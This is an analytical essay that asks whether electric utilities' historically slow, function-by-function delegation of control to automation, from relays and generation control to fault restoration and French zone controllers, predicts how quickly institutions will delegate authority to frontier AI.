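# Whether Utility Conservatism Predicts Slow Delegation of Authority to Frontier AI

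## What does it mean to give a machine authority, and why look to the grid?

Delegating authority to a machine means letting it act without a person approving each action. Electric utilities took decades to do this in many parts of grid control, and people still hold overall command. Some observers infer from this record that other institutions will also be slow to delegate authority to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Others think the grid is a poor guide and expect competitive, lightly regulated businesses, especially software firms, to delegate much faster.

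The forecast rests on utilities' reputation for conservatism, which is familiar inside the industry. *AI energy demand means innovation must crackle in an unlikely place* (Madabushi, 2025), a commentary by a director at the venture arm of the utility company National Grid, starts from the premise that utilities have long been conservative about innovation. But conservatism about innovation is broader and vaguer than reluctance to delegate. A company can be slow to buy new equipment and then readily let it run unattended, or it can buy every new tool and stay strict about who may throw a switch.

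### Utilities and their control rooms

Power plants generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances, and local distribution lines, known as feeders, take it from substations to streets and buildings. Some utilities own all of this equipment and some own only part of it. In much of North America, a separate regional body directs the high-voltage grid while utilities own the wires. PJM, the largest of these bodies by customers served, covers 13 states and Washington, D.C.

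The grid stores little electricity, so generation has to match demand from moment to moment. A mismatch changes the frequency, which North American grids hold at 60 cycles per second. If the frequency drifts too far, equipment disconnects to avoid damage, and an outage can spread.

Operators prevent this by running the grid in real time from a control room. *Inside NV Energy's Control Room* (2026), by IBEW Local 1245, the union whose members work there, describes how the Nevada utility divides the job among desks. Distribution operators handle outages on local lines and coordinate switching with crews in the field. Transmission operators move power between substations and regions without overloading equipment, and balancing operators match generation, imports and exports to demand.

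Operators often have to decide what to do next with incomplete information. At the load desk in New England's regional control room, the operator reruns software every ten minutes to test new scenarios for balancing supply and demand. According to ISO New England's *Running the Electric Power Grid* (2016), the cheapest available plant then gets instructions to start up or produce more, or costlier plants get instructions to cut back. When a transmission line fails, an operator at NYISO, New York's grid operator, deals first with any line that is already overloaded and then with those that would overload if something else broke, taking the worst problem first. A distribution operator in Nevada can cut power to an entire neighbourhood to protect the public or a repair crew. Operators there also have to judge how crews are coping. The crews work around lines of 14,000 to 500,000 volts, and a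 lead operator told IBEW Local 1245 that the control room slows a job down if someone in the field sounds overwhelmed.

Operators train for this eight weeks a year, with simulations and regular testing for certification, according to PJM's *What Happens in the Control Room* (2026). Their employers are also legally bound by NERC's *Transmission Operations*, a reliability standard that requires each transmission operator (here meaning the organisation) to keep its area reliable through its own actions or by issuing operating instructions to others. The standard makes the organisation responsible for reliability but does not itself specify how many of those actions a machine may take.

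NYISO cannot physically start or stop a power plant, so its operators stay in constant contact with the utilities and generators that can. Giving a machine authority at NYISO would mean letting it issue orders that other companies carry out, which is a larger step than letting it control equipment directly.

### A ladder of authority

A machine's authority comes in degrees, and five are enough for most purposes:

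1. The machine informs: it shows a person what is happening.
2. It recommends an action, which a person carries out.
3. It acts after a person approves.
4. It acts unless a person vetoes the action in time.
5. It acts alone.

Human-factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, have long used finer scales, and the best known has ten levels. The word "automation" is less precise than any of these scales. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines it as a device or system independently doing what a human used to do. A program that works out where a power line has broken fits that definition, even if it cannot act on the line.

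A branch falling on a feeder can trip a breaker at the substation and black out, say, 2,000 customers, even though only one short stretch of the line is damaged. A person or a machine then has to find that stretch, open the switches on either side to isolate it, and close other switches to restore power to the healthy parts of the line, often through a neighbouring feeder. Software that does this job is called fault restoration automation, known in the industry as FLISR (fault location, isolation and service restoration).

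If the system only informs, the operator sees an open breaker on a screen, perhaps with an estimate of where the fault is, and works out the rest with a crew. A system that recommends also drafts the switching steps. The vendor G&W Electric (2019) describes a "semi-automatic" mode of this kind, in which control-room staff receive a report of suggested steps.

DTE, a utility in Michigan, is on this part of the ladder now. In 2023 it began a five-year programme to bring the software to all 3,300 of its feeders. DISTRIBUTECH's *Pioneering ADMS-FLISR Validation* (2026), a summary of a conference talk by a DTE manager, lists the order in which DTE is testing the functions against real faults: a manual check of how accurately the software locates faults, then automatic fault locating, then isolation in advisory mode, then restoration in advisory mode. By February 2026 DTE had reached advisory isolation.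 The software passes the location test if its estimate is within 800 feet of the actual fault or in the same protection zone. When it fails, engineers trace the error to its source, which may be the algorithm, a wrong map of the network or a faulty sensor. The same system can therefore be on different rungs for different functions, and even the last stage on DTE's list is advisory.

When a system acts after approval, the operator reads and approves the plan, and the software then works the switches. The operator still decides whether the steps happen but no longer performs them. "Advisory tool" usually means one with this level of authority or less. Approval adds time. G&W Electric says that automated restoration typically takes a few seconds, while restoration that a person validates can take five minutes or more.

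Delegation starts when the operator has only a veto over the software's plans. The software would announce a plan, wait perhaps a minute, and go ahead unless the operator cancelled it. How much control this leaves the operator depends on whether they are watching. A minute may be plenty on a calm afternoon, but in a storm with forty faults on the board, many plans would go through unread, and the arrangement would differ little from letting the software act alone.

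At the highest level of delegation, the software finds the fault, throws the switches and checks the result, and the operator learns of it afterwards. Engineers call this a closed loop because the system measures, decides, acts and measures again. People still choose which feeders the software covers and can switch it off, so a utility can delegate thousands of individual actions while its operators keep overall command.

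According to a manual from the software company Oracle, its restoration program can run as a closed loop or in a manual role, where an operator must intervene before any device moves. The program is the same in both cases, and its owner chooses how much authority to give it.

### Using a system, relying on it and letting it act

People often confuse three relationships with a machine. A person *uses* a system when it plays any part in the work. A person *relies* on it when its advice shapes their decisions. An institution *delegates* to it when the system acts without anyone approving the particular action. Figures on AI adoption nearly always measure use.

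Power companies can use AI without giving it authority over the grid. A survey by the consultancy EY found that over 70% of power and utility companies actively use AI, though only about one in five thought it had met expectations or made a significant difference. Those companies may be using it to forecast demand or summarise documents, so the 70% figure could be true even if no AI system had authority over a switch. In a 2026 presentation on AI in the control room, an engineer at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, still labels the human operator the "Brain of the Grid". *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) lists assisting that operator among the roles for AI.

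The same distinction applies in medicine. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) discuss an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors reported using AI, including for transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Transcription is use and a second opinion may become reliance, but in neither case has the doctor handed over the treatment decision. The example favours Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI spreads slowly, but the distinction holds whether or not they are right.

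Reliance is an awkward middle case because an operator who approves every switching plan without reading it keeps formal authority but leaves the judgement to the software. Detecting this requires knowing how often operators reject plans and whether they catch the bad ones, which permission settings do not show. Delegation can also be complete where a system is rarely used. A closed loop on a feeder that has two faults a year seldom acts, but it acts without an operator's approval, and a count of users or hours would not reveal that.

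### Frontier AI and the dispute over its spread

Most of today's frontier models are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and other data and can do many tasks without a purpose-built program for each. An AI agent is such a model given software tools to search the web, edit files or run programs over many steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement. It grades agents by the user's role, from directing all the work at the lowest level, through approving, to only observing at the highest. It mainly argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A designer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let one that can only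 call a calculator run unsupervised.

That is the same separation as in Oracle's two modes, and it is why the ladder fits both cases. But the ladder measures only how far people have withdrawn from approving actions, not how much the machine can reach. Restoration software operates a known set of switches, while a coding agent with access to a company's computers can do many things that nobody listed beforehand. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users of that coding agent tend to stop approving each step, though they also interrupt it more often.

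In the wider debate over how quickly institutions will adopt AI, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", as electricity and the internet were, and that it will spread over decades while people keep control. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) is the latest statement of this view. Its authors expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society more than any shortage of capability does.

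Their opponents doubt that past technologies are a guide to one that may eventually do everything a person can. In the pseudonymous blog post *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will get that far, and sees no reason why AI could not also manage other AIs.

### What the inference needs

Forecasters call the set of past cases from which they draw a prediction a reference class. Utilities are a tempting one for frontier AI, because they have decades of experience with machines that could act, and because it is usually possible to say whether an operator had to approve an action. To get from their record to a forecast, though, one has to accept three claims:

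- Utilities were slow to delegate authority.
- The causes of that slowness are known.
- Those causes are present in the other institutions that are now deciding what frontier AI may do.

It is fairer to measure a utility's delay from when a machine could do the job reliably at a price the utility could afford than from the first prototype, which makes almost any industry look timid. A company that turns down a faulty product is not being slow. The measurement should end when the utility delegates authority to the machine, but many histories of technology record only when a system was installed.

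What the utilities' record suggests about the future depends on why they waited. If they waited mainly because the software kept getting faults wrong, their record largely reflects bad software, and a much better machine might be given authority quickly. If they waited because a mistake could kill a line worker or black out a city, better software would help less, since somebody would still have to show that it was safe enough. If they waited because regulators gave them little reward for moving sooner, their record reflects how utilities earn money.

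Whether those causes exist elsewhere depends on the institution. A hospital shares the fear of irreversible harm. A software company can often undo a bad change within minutes, and its competitors may not wait. The grid's record could therefore be a sound guide to how hospitals will delegate authority but a poor one for software companies, even if the account of utilities is correct.

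## How long did utilities take to let machines act?

The time utilities took varied widely by job. They let machines disconnect faulty lines in the first decades of the twentieth century and adjust power plants by the 1950s. Many still want an operator to approve the switching that reconnects customers after a fault, although Taiwan's power company automated part of that job in the 1990s.

The dates below are approximate, and those for the older functions are precise only to the decade, because companies adopted the equipment one by one. "First use" is when a utility first let the machine act without approval, and "wide use" is when that became normal across a large part of the industry.

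| Function | First use | Wide use | What people kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | 1900s | 1920s | Engineers choose the settings |
| Automatic generation control | Late 1920s | 1950s | Operators set export schedules, choose the plants that take part and can suspend the loop |
| Automatic load shedding | Scattered use before 1965 | 1970s | Planners choose the trigger and the customers; operators decide when to reconnect them |
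| Pre-programmed emergency schemes | 1960s | 1980s | Engineers write the rules; operators arm and disarm many of the schemes |
| Regional voltage control | 1970s (Japan, France) | 1980s in France, later in Italy; still rare in North America | Operators set target voltages |
| Fault restoration automation | 1990s (Taiwan) | Not yet | Ranges from approving every plan to choosing which feeders the software covers |
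| Zone controllers on the French grid | By 2022 | Not yet | The control centre sets the targets |

### Relays and emergency automation

A short circuit can push many times the normal current through a line and wreck equipment in well under a second. A protective relay measures the current or voltage at one point, compares it with a setting that engineers chose beforehand, and opens a circuit breaker if the measurement crosses that setting. On a high-voltage line this takes about a tenth of a second, less time than an operator needs to notice an alarm. The main alternative to a relay was a fuse, which also works without human approval, so utilities' early adoption of relays is weak evidence that they trusted machines.

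Utilities' reaction when a relay caused a disaster is better evidence. On 9 November 1965 a relay near Niagara Falls tripped unexpectedly, and the failures that followed cut off 30 million customers in eight US states and Ontario. *Calculating the Grid* (Cohn, Molzahn and Dhople, 2025), a history of power engineering and computing that draws on interviews with 41 engineers, describes the event. The relay had worked as designed, but its setting was too low for the load the line had come to carry. Utilities responded by giving machines more authority, whereas an industry that distrusted automation on principle might have taken authority away from them.

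Utilities installed relays that disconnect customers when the frequency falls. After a large power plant fails, the frequency drops within seconds. If it drops far enough, other plants disconnect to protect their turbines, which makes the shortage worse. Automatic load shedding stops this by cutting demand. A relay might disconnect one block of feeders at 59.3 hertz and another at 59.0, until demand matches the remaining supply. A few utilities had such relays before 1965, and in the decade after that year's blackout they became ordinary equipment across North America.

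This gave machines a great deal of authority. A distribution operator in Nevada can black out a neighbourhood to protect a repair crew, but load-shedding relays can cut power to hundreds of them without anyone's approval. People kept the decisions they had time to make, such as which feeders to exempt because they serve a hospital, how much demand to put in each block and when to reconnect everyone.

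Remedial action schemes, also called special protection systems, respond to an emergency in one part of the grid with a pre-programmed action in another. For example, if the main line out of a hydroelectric region trips while carrying more than a certain amount of power, a scheme might immediately disconnect two of the region's generators. Engineers find the right response by simulating the failure beforehand, and operators often arm the scheme only when flows are high enough to need it. These schemes became common in western North America, where long lines connect dams to distant cities. They act without anyone's approval, but only in response to the events they were programmed to handle.

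The 1965 blackout also led utilities to buy computers. Bruce Wollenberg, one of the engineers whom Cohn and colleagues interviewed, started work in 1966 and was soon discussing new systems with Consolidated Edison in New York. He and his colleagues later installed programs to calculate power flows in real time there and at other utilities. Control centres also began using computers to test what would happen if a particular line or plant failed. Operators received the results and decided what to do about them. Utilities thus responded to the blackout with relays that act alone within seconds and, for decisions that allow time to think, software that only informs operators.

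### Automatic generation control, step by step

Automatic generation control is a fairer test than relays, because people did the job first. Early operators balanced supply and demand using telephones, hand-drawn charts and experience. Automatic frequency controllers appeared in the late 1920s, and by the 1950s many North American utilities used closed-loop systems that also corrected the flows between neighbouring areas. Cohn and colleagues report that by 1965 computers were helping with this control and with dividing production among power plants to minimise cost.

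The difficulty comes from connecting one utility's grid to another's. Each area must balance its own supply and demand, but all connected areas share one frequency. When it falls, operators in every area see the drop, but they can't tell from the frequency alone which area's demand has risen.

The solution, as Iowa State University's *AGC (Chapter 9 of W&W)*, a set of course notes, explains, is to look at exports as well. If the frequency falls while an area is exporting more than it agreed to, the shortage is somewhere else and the area's plants are already helping. If the frequency falls while its exports are below schedule, the shortage is at home. A single number, the area control error (ACE), combines the two measurements:

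**ACE = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)**

Exports are measured in megawatts and frequency in hertz, so the frequency bias B, in megawatts per hertz, converts the frequency error to megawatts. Without it, export errors of hundreds of megawatts would far outweigh frequency errors of a few hundredths of a hertz. Ideally, B equals how much the area's output naturally changes when the frequency moves by one hertz. A positive ACE means the area is producing too much, and a negative ACE means it is producing too little.

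Suppose an area called North has agreed to export 150 megawatts to its only neighbour, South. The frequency is exactly 60 hertz when demand in South rises by 25 megawatts.

1. Turbines in both areas slow down slightly. Each has a governor, a device that lets in more steam or water when the turbine slows. North's governors add 1,000 megawatts for each hertz that the frequency falls, and South's add 1,500. A fall of 0.01 hertz therefore brings 10 megawatts from North and 15 from South. Together they cover the new demand, and the frequency settles at 59.99 hertz.
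2. North's extra 10 megawatts flow to South, so the meters on the lines between them now show 160 megawatts.
3. Each control centre's computer works out its own ACE. North's is (160 − 150) + 1,000 × (−0.01) = 10 − 10 = 0. South counts its imports as negative exports, so its ACE is (−160 + 150) + 1,500 × (−0.01) = −10 − 15 = −25 megawatts.
4. North's computer changes nothing. South's sends signals to its plants to produce 25 megawatts more, divided among them according to rules that people have set.
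5. As those plants speed up production, the frequency returns to 60 hertz, North's governors withdraw their help, and the flow goes back to 150 megawatts.

The computers keep measuring and send a new correction every few seconds. At one every four seconds, that is 21,600 corrections a day, far too many for anyone to approve individually. Operators still agree on export schedules with their neighbours, decide which plants take part, and can suspend the automatic corrections when something looks wrong.

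The course notes credit this method to engineers led by Nathan Cohn, a pioneer of the field, but wrongly give his employer as General Electric. According to Bloor, in *Nathan Cohn*, a memorial tribute from the National Academy of Engineering, he joined the Leeds & Northrup Company, which made measuring instruments and control equipment, after graduating from MIT in 1927 and stayed for 48 years. Utilities that bought the company's controllers were letting an outside supplier's equipment adjust the output of their power plants. According to the notes, the method is still in use in its basic form.

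Utilities were much slower to change the equipment itself. In the late 1960s, nearly two decades after digital computers went on sale, they still held on to analog machines, which represent quantities by physical signals such as voltages. The industry didn't finish switching to digital until the mid-1980s. Analog controllers had been adjusting power plants all along, so dating automation by the arrival of digital computers would wrongly suggest that utilities waited decades to automate.

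Even that delay was partly due to the lack of a machine that could do the job. Early digital computers had too little memory for the equations of a large network. Almost all the entries in the matrix that describes such a network are zero, because each connection point links to only a few others. In a model of the north-eastern US grid with 25,000 connection points, 99.986% of the entries are zero. In 1967 William Tinney, an engineer at the Bonneville Power Administration, published a way to avoid calculating with the zeros. An engineer interviewed by Cohn and colleagues remembered that the physical simulators utilities had used until then disappeared within two years.

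### Voltage: the same physics, different authority

Every large generator has a regulator that automatically holds the voltage at the generator's terminals. Countries differ in whether people or machines coordinate the generators across a region. France's national utility began automating this coordination with closed control loops at the end of the 1970s. In each loop, a computer measured the voltage at a representative substation and adjusted several power plants together to keep it on target. Japanese utilities also automated this coordination early, and Italy tried regional loops in the 1980s before building a national system on top of them. In North America, operators mostly still coordinate the generators themselves, giving each plant a voltage to hold and changing those targets or switching equipment in and out as conditions change.

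Electricity behaves the same way in France and North America, so a need for speed cannot explain why France automated voltage control and North America did not. Someone forecasting from the French case alone would expect much faster delegation than someone forecasting from the North American record.

It is hard to say who was right. In 1983 a sudden collapse of voltage blacked out much of Sweden, and Cohn and colleagues list other collapses that decade in Quebec, Belgium, France, Japan and the United States. Their list includes countries with and without regional loops. Simulations had shown the Swedish grid to be stable, and one researcher recalled that "systems were collapsing, and people didn't understand why". A loop designed with the same models could have contained the same mistakes. Later progress came from better theory as well as faster computers, so North American utilities had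 at least a respectable reason to wait in the 1980s, though that reason has since weakened.

### Restoring power after a fault

The industry's reputation for slowness is better supported in the case of automated fault restoration. In *Riding the Next Wave of Smart Grid Automation*, Ockwell writes that Taiwan Power Company had what most people consider the first fully automated system in 1998. It covered about 800 feeders and cut the typical time to restore power to undamaged sections from 60 minutes to 20 seconds. He writes that North American utilities were slow by comparison to adopt unattended switching. Ockwell was chief technology officer of a company that sells such systems.

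*Implementation of Feeder Automation Using Colored Petri Nets* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a less complete delegation in Taiwan, where the company has had an automation system since 1991. When a feeder fails, equipment at the substation isolates the damaged stretch and restores power to the customers between the substation and the fault, all within 20 seconds. The system spends the next 20 seconds working out how to supply the customers beyond the fault, then proposes the switching to a dispatcher, as operators are called there. "Fully automated" is therefore too strong, at least for the system that Lin and colleagues describe. The company aims to cut the average restoration time from 58 minutes to less than five.

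The near side is easier to restore, because once the damaged stretch is isolated, the only step is normally to close the breaker at the substation. Supplying the far side means borrowing capacity from a neighbouring feeder, and there may be several to choose from. In a simulation by Lin and colleagues, a failed feeder had been carrying 176.5 amperes. One neighbouring feeder had 264 amperes to spare and another had 227, so the program chose the first, after checking that the transformer behind it could also take the load. When the researchers reduced the transformer's spare capacity to 154 amperes, the program had to move some other customers to a different transformer before it could reconnect anyone. A mistake in transferring load could overload healthy equipment and extend the outage.

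A vendor can build that division into its product. Even in automatic mode, Oracle's software hands the plan to an operator if it finds that the switching would cause an overload. A utility that chooses automatic mode has therefore delegated only the straightforward faults.

American utilities installed a lot of this equipment after 2009, when the federal government began paying part of the cost. Of the 48 projects that the programme funded to make local grids more reliable, 42 had automated feeder switching, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Reliability Improvements from the Application of Distribution Automation Technologies* (2012).

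The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce outage Impact and Duration* (2014) has the best figures on how the systems performed. Five utilities recorded 266 operations between April 2013 and March 2014, or about one a week for each utility. In an average outage, the software reduced the number of customers who lost power by up to 45% and the total minutes they spent without it by up to 51%. Some of the systems switched automatically, while others waited for an operator to validate the plan. The percentages combine both kinds, so they are good evidence that the technology worked but do not show how much better it worked without operator approval.

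Requiring approval probably matters most for the number of customers counted as losing power. American utilities usually leave interruptions of five minutes or less out of that count. If an operator takes six minutes to check a plan that software could have carried out in 30 seconds, everyone on the street counts as interrupted, when otherwise nobody would have. A utility that insists on approval can therefore lose much of the measured benefit of a system it has already paid for.

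DTE, the Michigan utility, was still testing isolation in advisory mode in February 2026. It had already automated equipment on 55 circuits in an earlier federal project, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Detroit Edison Company SmartCurrents Final Project Description* (2014). Even if DTE completes its current five-year programme on time, in 2028, it will finish about 30 years after Taiwan Power's system.

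Some of that time goes into correcting records. The software can draw up a safe switching plan only if its model of the network is accurate, so DTE's engineers are working through the feeders over three years to correct it. For each feeder, they find out why the power-flow calculation fails, fix the data, reload it and check the result. DISTRIBUTECH's *DTE’s Strategic Path to Achieving Grid-Wide Distribution Power Flow (DPF) Convergence* (2027), the summary of a talk planned for next March, lists the errors found so far, including wrong voltage levels, switches entered with their two ends reversed and transformers whose recorded wiring does not match the equipment upstream. No utility should let software operate switches that are recorded incorrectly, however good the software is. Delay is fairly measured from when a machine could do the job reliably, and on some feeders DTE has barely reached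 that point.

DTE has also delegated more authority to machines than its advisory tests suggest. ClickOnDetroit's *DTE Energy's smart reclosers aim to reduce outages, protect residents* (2025) describes reclosers, automatic switches mounted along the lines, that locate damage, reroute power and cut off fallen wires. The company expected to have more than 1,200 of them by the end of 2025, and credited them with preventing over 16,000 outages that year. DTE is carefully testing the central software, which would have wider authority because it would coordinate switching across whole feeders.

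Other utilities are in between. About 20% of National Grid's customers in Massachusetts are on feeders with restoration software switched on, according to DISTRIBUTECH (2026). Cobb EMC, a cooperative near Atlanta, installed fault sensors in 2003 and added central restoration software in 2008, according to Ockwell. POWER reports that Ho Chi Minh City's utility in Vietnam ran a trial on eight feeders in 2014 and began a wider rollout in 2016, aiming to automate its whole medium-voltage network. Two years is quick for the industry, but the rollout date does not show when operators stopped approving the switching.

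### A recent closed loop in France

France's transmission operator, RTE, has recently delegated a decision that looks much more like an operator's normal work. Wind and solar farms in some districts can briefly produce more power than the local lines can carry. Instead of building lines for those few hours, RTE plans to reduce the farms' output and pay the owners for what they lose. RTE estimates that this policy made room for 18 gigawatts of extra generation between 2021 and 2024, according to the French energy regulator's *Rapport Indicateurs smartgrids 2025* (CRE, 2025). RTE also estimates that the policy saved about €1.8 billion of investment, while the reduced output costs around €15 million a year.

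The policy works only if somebody reduces the right farms' output at the right moment, and by no more than necessary. RTE is giving that job to what it calls adaptive zone controllers, or NAZA. Parisot (2025), in *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, describes each one as a closed loop that covers about ten substations. It uses model predictive control, a method that works roughly as follows:

1. The controller measures the flows in its zone and uses a model of the local grid to predict them over the next few moments.
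2. It compares possible sequences of actions and picks the one that keeps every line within its limits at the lowest cost.
3. It carries out only the first action in that sequence.
4. It measures again and makes a new plan, so that errors in the prediction do not build up.

The controller calculates its response from the state of the grid at the time, whereas a pre-programmed emergency scheme follows a fixed list of events and responses. RTE still limits the controller's authority. In Parisot's description, the control room plans days to minutes ahead and sets targets for the zone controllers, which act within seconds, while protective equipment acts within milliseconds.

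RTE had three of these controllers at the end of 2022 and 15 at the end of 2024. CRE has set it a target of 50 more between 2025 and 2028, which would bring the total to 65. *Zonal congestion management mixing large battery storage systems and generation curtailment* (Straub, Olaru and colleagues, 2018), written partly by RTE staff, reports an earlier test of the same control method on RTE data, in a simulation that also included batteries. Even counting from that simulation, RTE had 15 working controllers in about six years.

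RTE is still testing the controllers. *Use of co-simulation for zonal congestion management systems to assess the resiliency* (Giraud, Bonhomme and Rahmoun, 2026) describes simulators that RTE built to see how the controllers perform when communications fail. In its latest network plan, RTE (2025) expects much more of this kind of intervention by 2035, so the controllers' authority may matter more each year even if its formal limits stay the same.

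### Does speed explain the dates?

Many of these dates fit a simple rule. Utilities gave machines the narrow jobs that people were too slow to do, and kept the slower decisions that call for judgment. Relays, load shedding and emergency schemes fit this rule, as do the programs that utilities bought after 1965 to test for possible failures, since operators had time to read the results. Automatic generation control fits reasonably well too. People could hold the frequency by hand on a small system, but this became harder as utilities connected their grids and also had to control exports.

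Other cases fit this pattern poorly, because machines took over decisions that operators had time to make. Dividing production among power plants at the lowest cost is not urgent, since a plant that runs a few minutes too long wastes fuel but does little other harm. Yet computers were helping with that calculation by 1965, and Iowa State University lists sending out the resulting signals among the functions of automatic generation control. French voltage control and RTE's zone controllers are further examples.

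In each of these exceptions, engineers could write down the goal and measure whether the machine had reached it. They could calculate the cheapest mix of power plants, or the smallest cut in wind power that keeps a line within its limits. This also helps explain why Taiwan Power's system acts alone on the near side of a fault but refers decisions about the far side, where there are more choices, to a dispatcher. It suggests a test for later cases, because people can usually tell before delegating a job whether it has a clear goal and a measurable result.

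"Judgment" is less useful for prediction, because people tend to say a job needs judgment while a person is doing it and call it routine once a machine takes over. In 2015, deciding which wind farms to cut back, and by how much, would have sounded like a matter of operator judgment.

Neither speed nor a clear goal explains why North American utilities left voltage control decisions with their operators. The French had shown by the 1980s that a closed loop could control voltage across a whole country, with a target that anyone could check on a meter. North American utilities had the same kinds of generators and could have bought similar computers.

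## Why did utilities hold back where they did?

Weak computers and good older equipment delayed digital control, and a shortage of money delayed automatic switches. Many utilities that already had the switches still required an operator's approval, most likely because a rare mistake could kill someone, while the benefit of dropping that requirement would go mainly to customers.

Ownership probably explains much of the contrast between French and North American voltage control. A single national utility ran the French grid, so its computers could adjust several power plants without another company's permission. *Biography of a Technology*, a dissertation on the North American grid, describes a network that many independent owners pieced together over 85 years, with "shared management and divided authority". Automatic generation control suits such a network because each area corrects only its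 own plants, whereas a regional voltage loop may have to control plants owned by other companies. This explanation is incomplete because some American utilities in the 1980s owned several large plants in one region and could have built a loop around those.

### Old tools that still worked

Power companies readily adopted analog computers before the Second World War. *Transitions From Analog to Digital Computing in Electric Power Systems* (Cohn, 2015) examines why they kept these machines so long for economy loading, the job of dividing production among power plants at the lowest cost. Users wanted a machine to have inherent capabilities as well as explicit ones.

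One of those inherent capabilities may have been the analyzer's resemblance to the grid. From the 1930s, engineers studied power flows on network analyzers, which were scale models of the grid. In an early debate over a paper on digital methods, one engineer argued that this resemblance gave the analyzer "a very decided psychological advantage". According to Cohn and colleagues, the paper's author suspected that 18 years of using analyzers had shaped how engineers thought about the problem.

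Limited memory was the other obstacle. In the 1950s, digital machines with two kilobytes of memory could solve networks of about 50 connection points, according to the National Academies' *Analytic Research Foundations for the Next-Generation Electric Grid* (2016). Utilities dropped their simulators soon after Tinney eased that limit in 1967, which suggests that engineers gave up old habits quickly when the new tool was plainly better.

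Utilities sometimes accepted a new method only after a disaster. Göran Andersson, an engineer interviewed by Cohn and colleagues, developed a way to calculate how much load a grid could take before its voltage collapsed. He had trouble persuading other engineers, who saw the idea as "an exotic animal". They adopted it after the Swedish blackout of 1983.

The long life of grid equipment slows change even when nobody objects to it. If equipment lasts 20 years and a utility replaces it only when it wears out, about 5% is replaced each year, and the last of the old type would be retired 20 years after the utility stopped buying it. In statistics on installed equipment, this delay would look like reluctance.

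Equipment life cannot explain why utilities still required operators to approve actions that their equipment could already perform. *A Truly "Self-Healing" Distribution Grid Requires Technology AND Operational Change* (Gilbert, Gelbien and Rogers, 2009) reports that NSTAR, a Massachusetts utility, had put 1,200 remote-controlled switches on its lines, and that 705 of its 862 main overhead circuits had them. Operators still worked out and ordered each step of a restoration on 695 of those circuits. Software recommended the steps on the other ten, but it did not restore power by itself on any of the 705.

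NSTAR planned to move 615 overhead circuits to fully automatic restoration in stages, so that operators could test each level and come to accept it. Gilbert and colleagues expected this to be a significant change for experienced operators, and considered monitoring essential for both trust and safety. NSTAR also had less to gain from full automation than a utility with hand-operated switches, because its operators could usually restore most customers within five minutes by remote control.

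### Money, and a grant in Chattanooga

Money was clearly the limit at EPB, the city-owned utility of Chattanooga, Tennessee. In 2008 it compared ways of reducing outages, including burying lines and cutting back trees, and concluded that automatic switches were the best value. It expected the work to take 10 to 12 years. A federal grant in 2009 cut that to two and a half years, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ICE Calculator Case Study Overview*.

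EPB installed 1,200 automatic switches on 171 circuits. It enabled the first in spring 2011 and had the whole system running a year later. Switching routinely takes one or two seconds, which leaves no time for an operator to approve it. EPB had therefore delegated switching authority across its whole territory about a decade before DTE began its current programme.

The grant did not change EPB's operators or the physics of its grid, so it is strong evidence that funding had determined how fast EPB automated. But EPB had already chosen automation and owned a fibre-optic network that could connect the switches. Each utility decided how much authority to give the equipment its grant paid for, and other utilities funded by the same federal programme bought restoration systems but still had operators validate the plans.

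Oak Ridge National Laboratory compared outages in 2010 and 2015, excluding major storms. The average customer's time without power fell from 112 minutes a year to 61.8, and the average number of interruptions fell from 1.42 to 0.69. The laboratory valued the improvement at $26.8 million a year, against an annualised cost of $5.6 million. A comparison of two years cannot rule out other causes, but the project's benefits would have exceeded its cost even if automation had produced only a quarter of the improvement.

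The investment returned almost five times its cost, but EPB needed a grant for it because customers received nearly all of the benefit. EPB's own direct saving was about $150 per outage, from crew trips it no longer had to make.

The gain was larger in a storm. In July 2012 about 41,000 customers lost power for less than five minutes, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimated that without automation they would have waited an average of 16.8 hours. That average is too high, because 16.8 hours is how long ten crews would have needed to restore all 56 damaged feeders, at three crew-hours each. Crews would have restored many feeders sooner, so the average wait would have been closer to ten hours.

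Scarce capital is a weaker explanation today. According to T&D World's *Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions*, members of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, expected to spend about $208 billion on the grid in 2025, including roughly $66.5 billion on local distribution. EPB's project cost about $280 per customer. At that price, automating the lines for the roughly 160 million US electricity customers would cost around $45 billion, although most utilities would also have to pay for a communications network, which EPB already had.

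### What regulators reward

Investor-owned utilities usually have no competitors for local delivery. A state commission sets prices that cover their reasonable costs and give them a return on their invested capital. It can also review a project afterwards and refuse to let the utility recover imprudent spending. *The Regulatory Compact and Its Consequences for Innovation*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, argues that this combination makes utilities favour the kinds of physical assets they have always built.

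Suppose a utility can meet rising demand by building a line for $50 million. It could instead spend $30 million on automation that has a 90% chance of meeting the demand. If the automation fails, the utility must build the line as well, for a total of $80 million. The expected cost of trying automation first is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 80 = $35 million, so customers should prefer it. But if the automation works, the utility earns a return on $30 million instead of $50 million, and if it fails, the commission may refuse to let the utility recover the $30 million.

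The rules are supposed to protect utilities from that kind of hindsight. Burns (1985), a report on the prudence test, advised commissions to examine the facts that a utility considered, or could have considered, when it made a decision. But commissions had relied clearly and solely on prudence in only a few recent cases, so a utility could not be sure how a review would go.

*Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior* (Lyon and Mayo, 2005) tests whether regulators acted opportunistically in the 1980s when they refused to let utilities recover some very large costs. A utility cannot take its money back once it has built a plant, which tempts regulators to cut what the utility is paid. If regulators were doing this, other utilities in the same state would also have had reason to invest less. Lyon and Mayo therefore examined all the utilities under each regulator, including those that had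 lost nothing, and found little evidence of opportunism.

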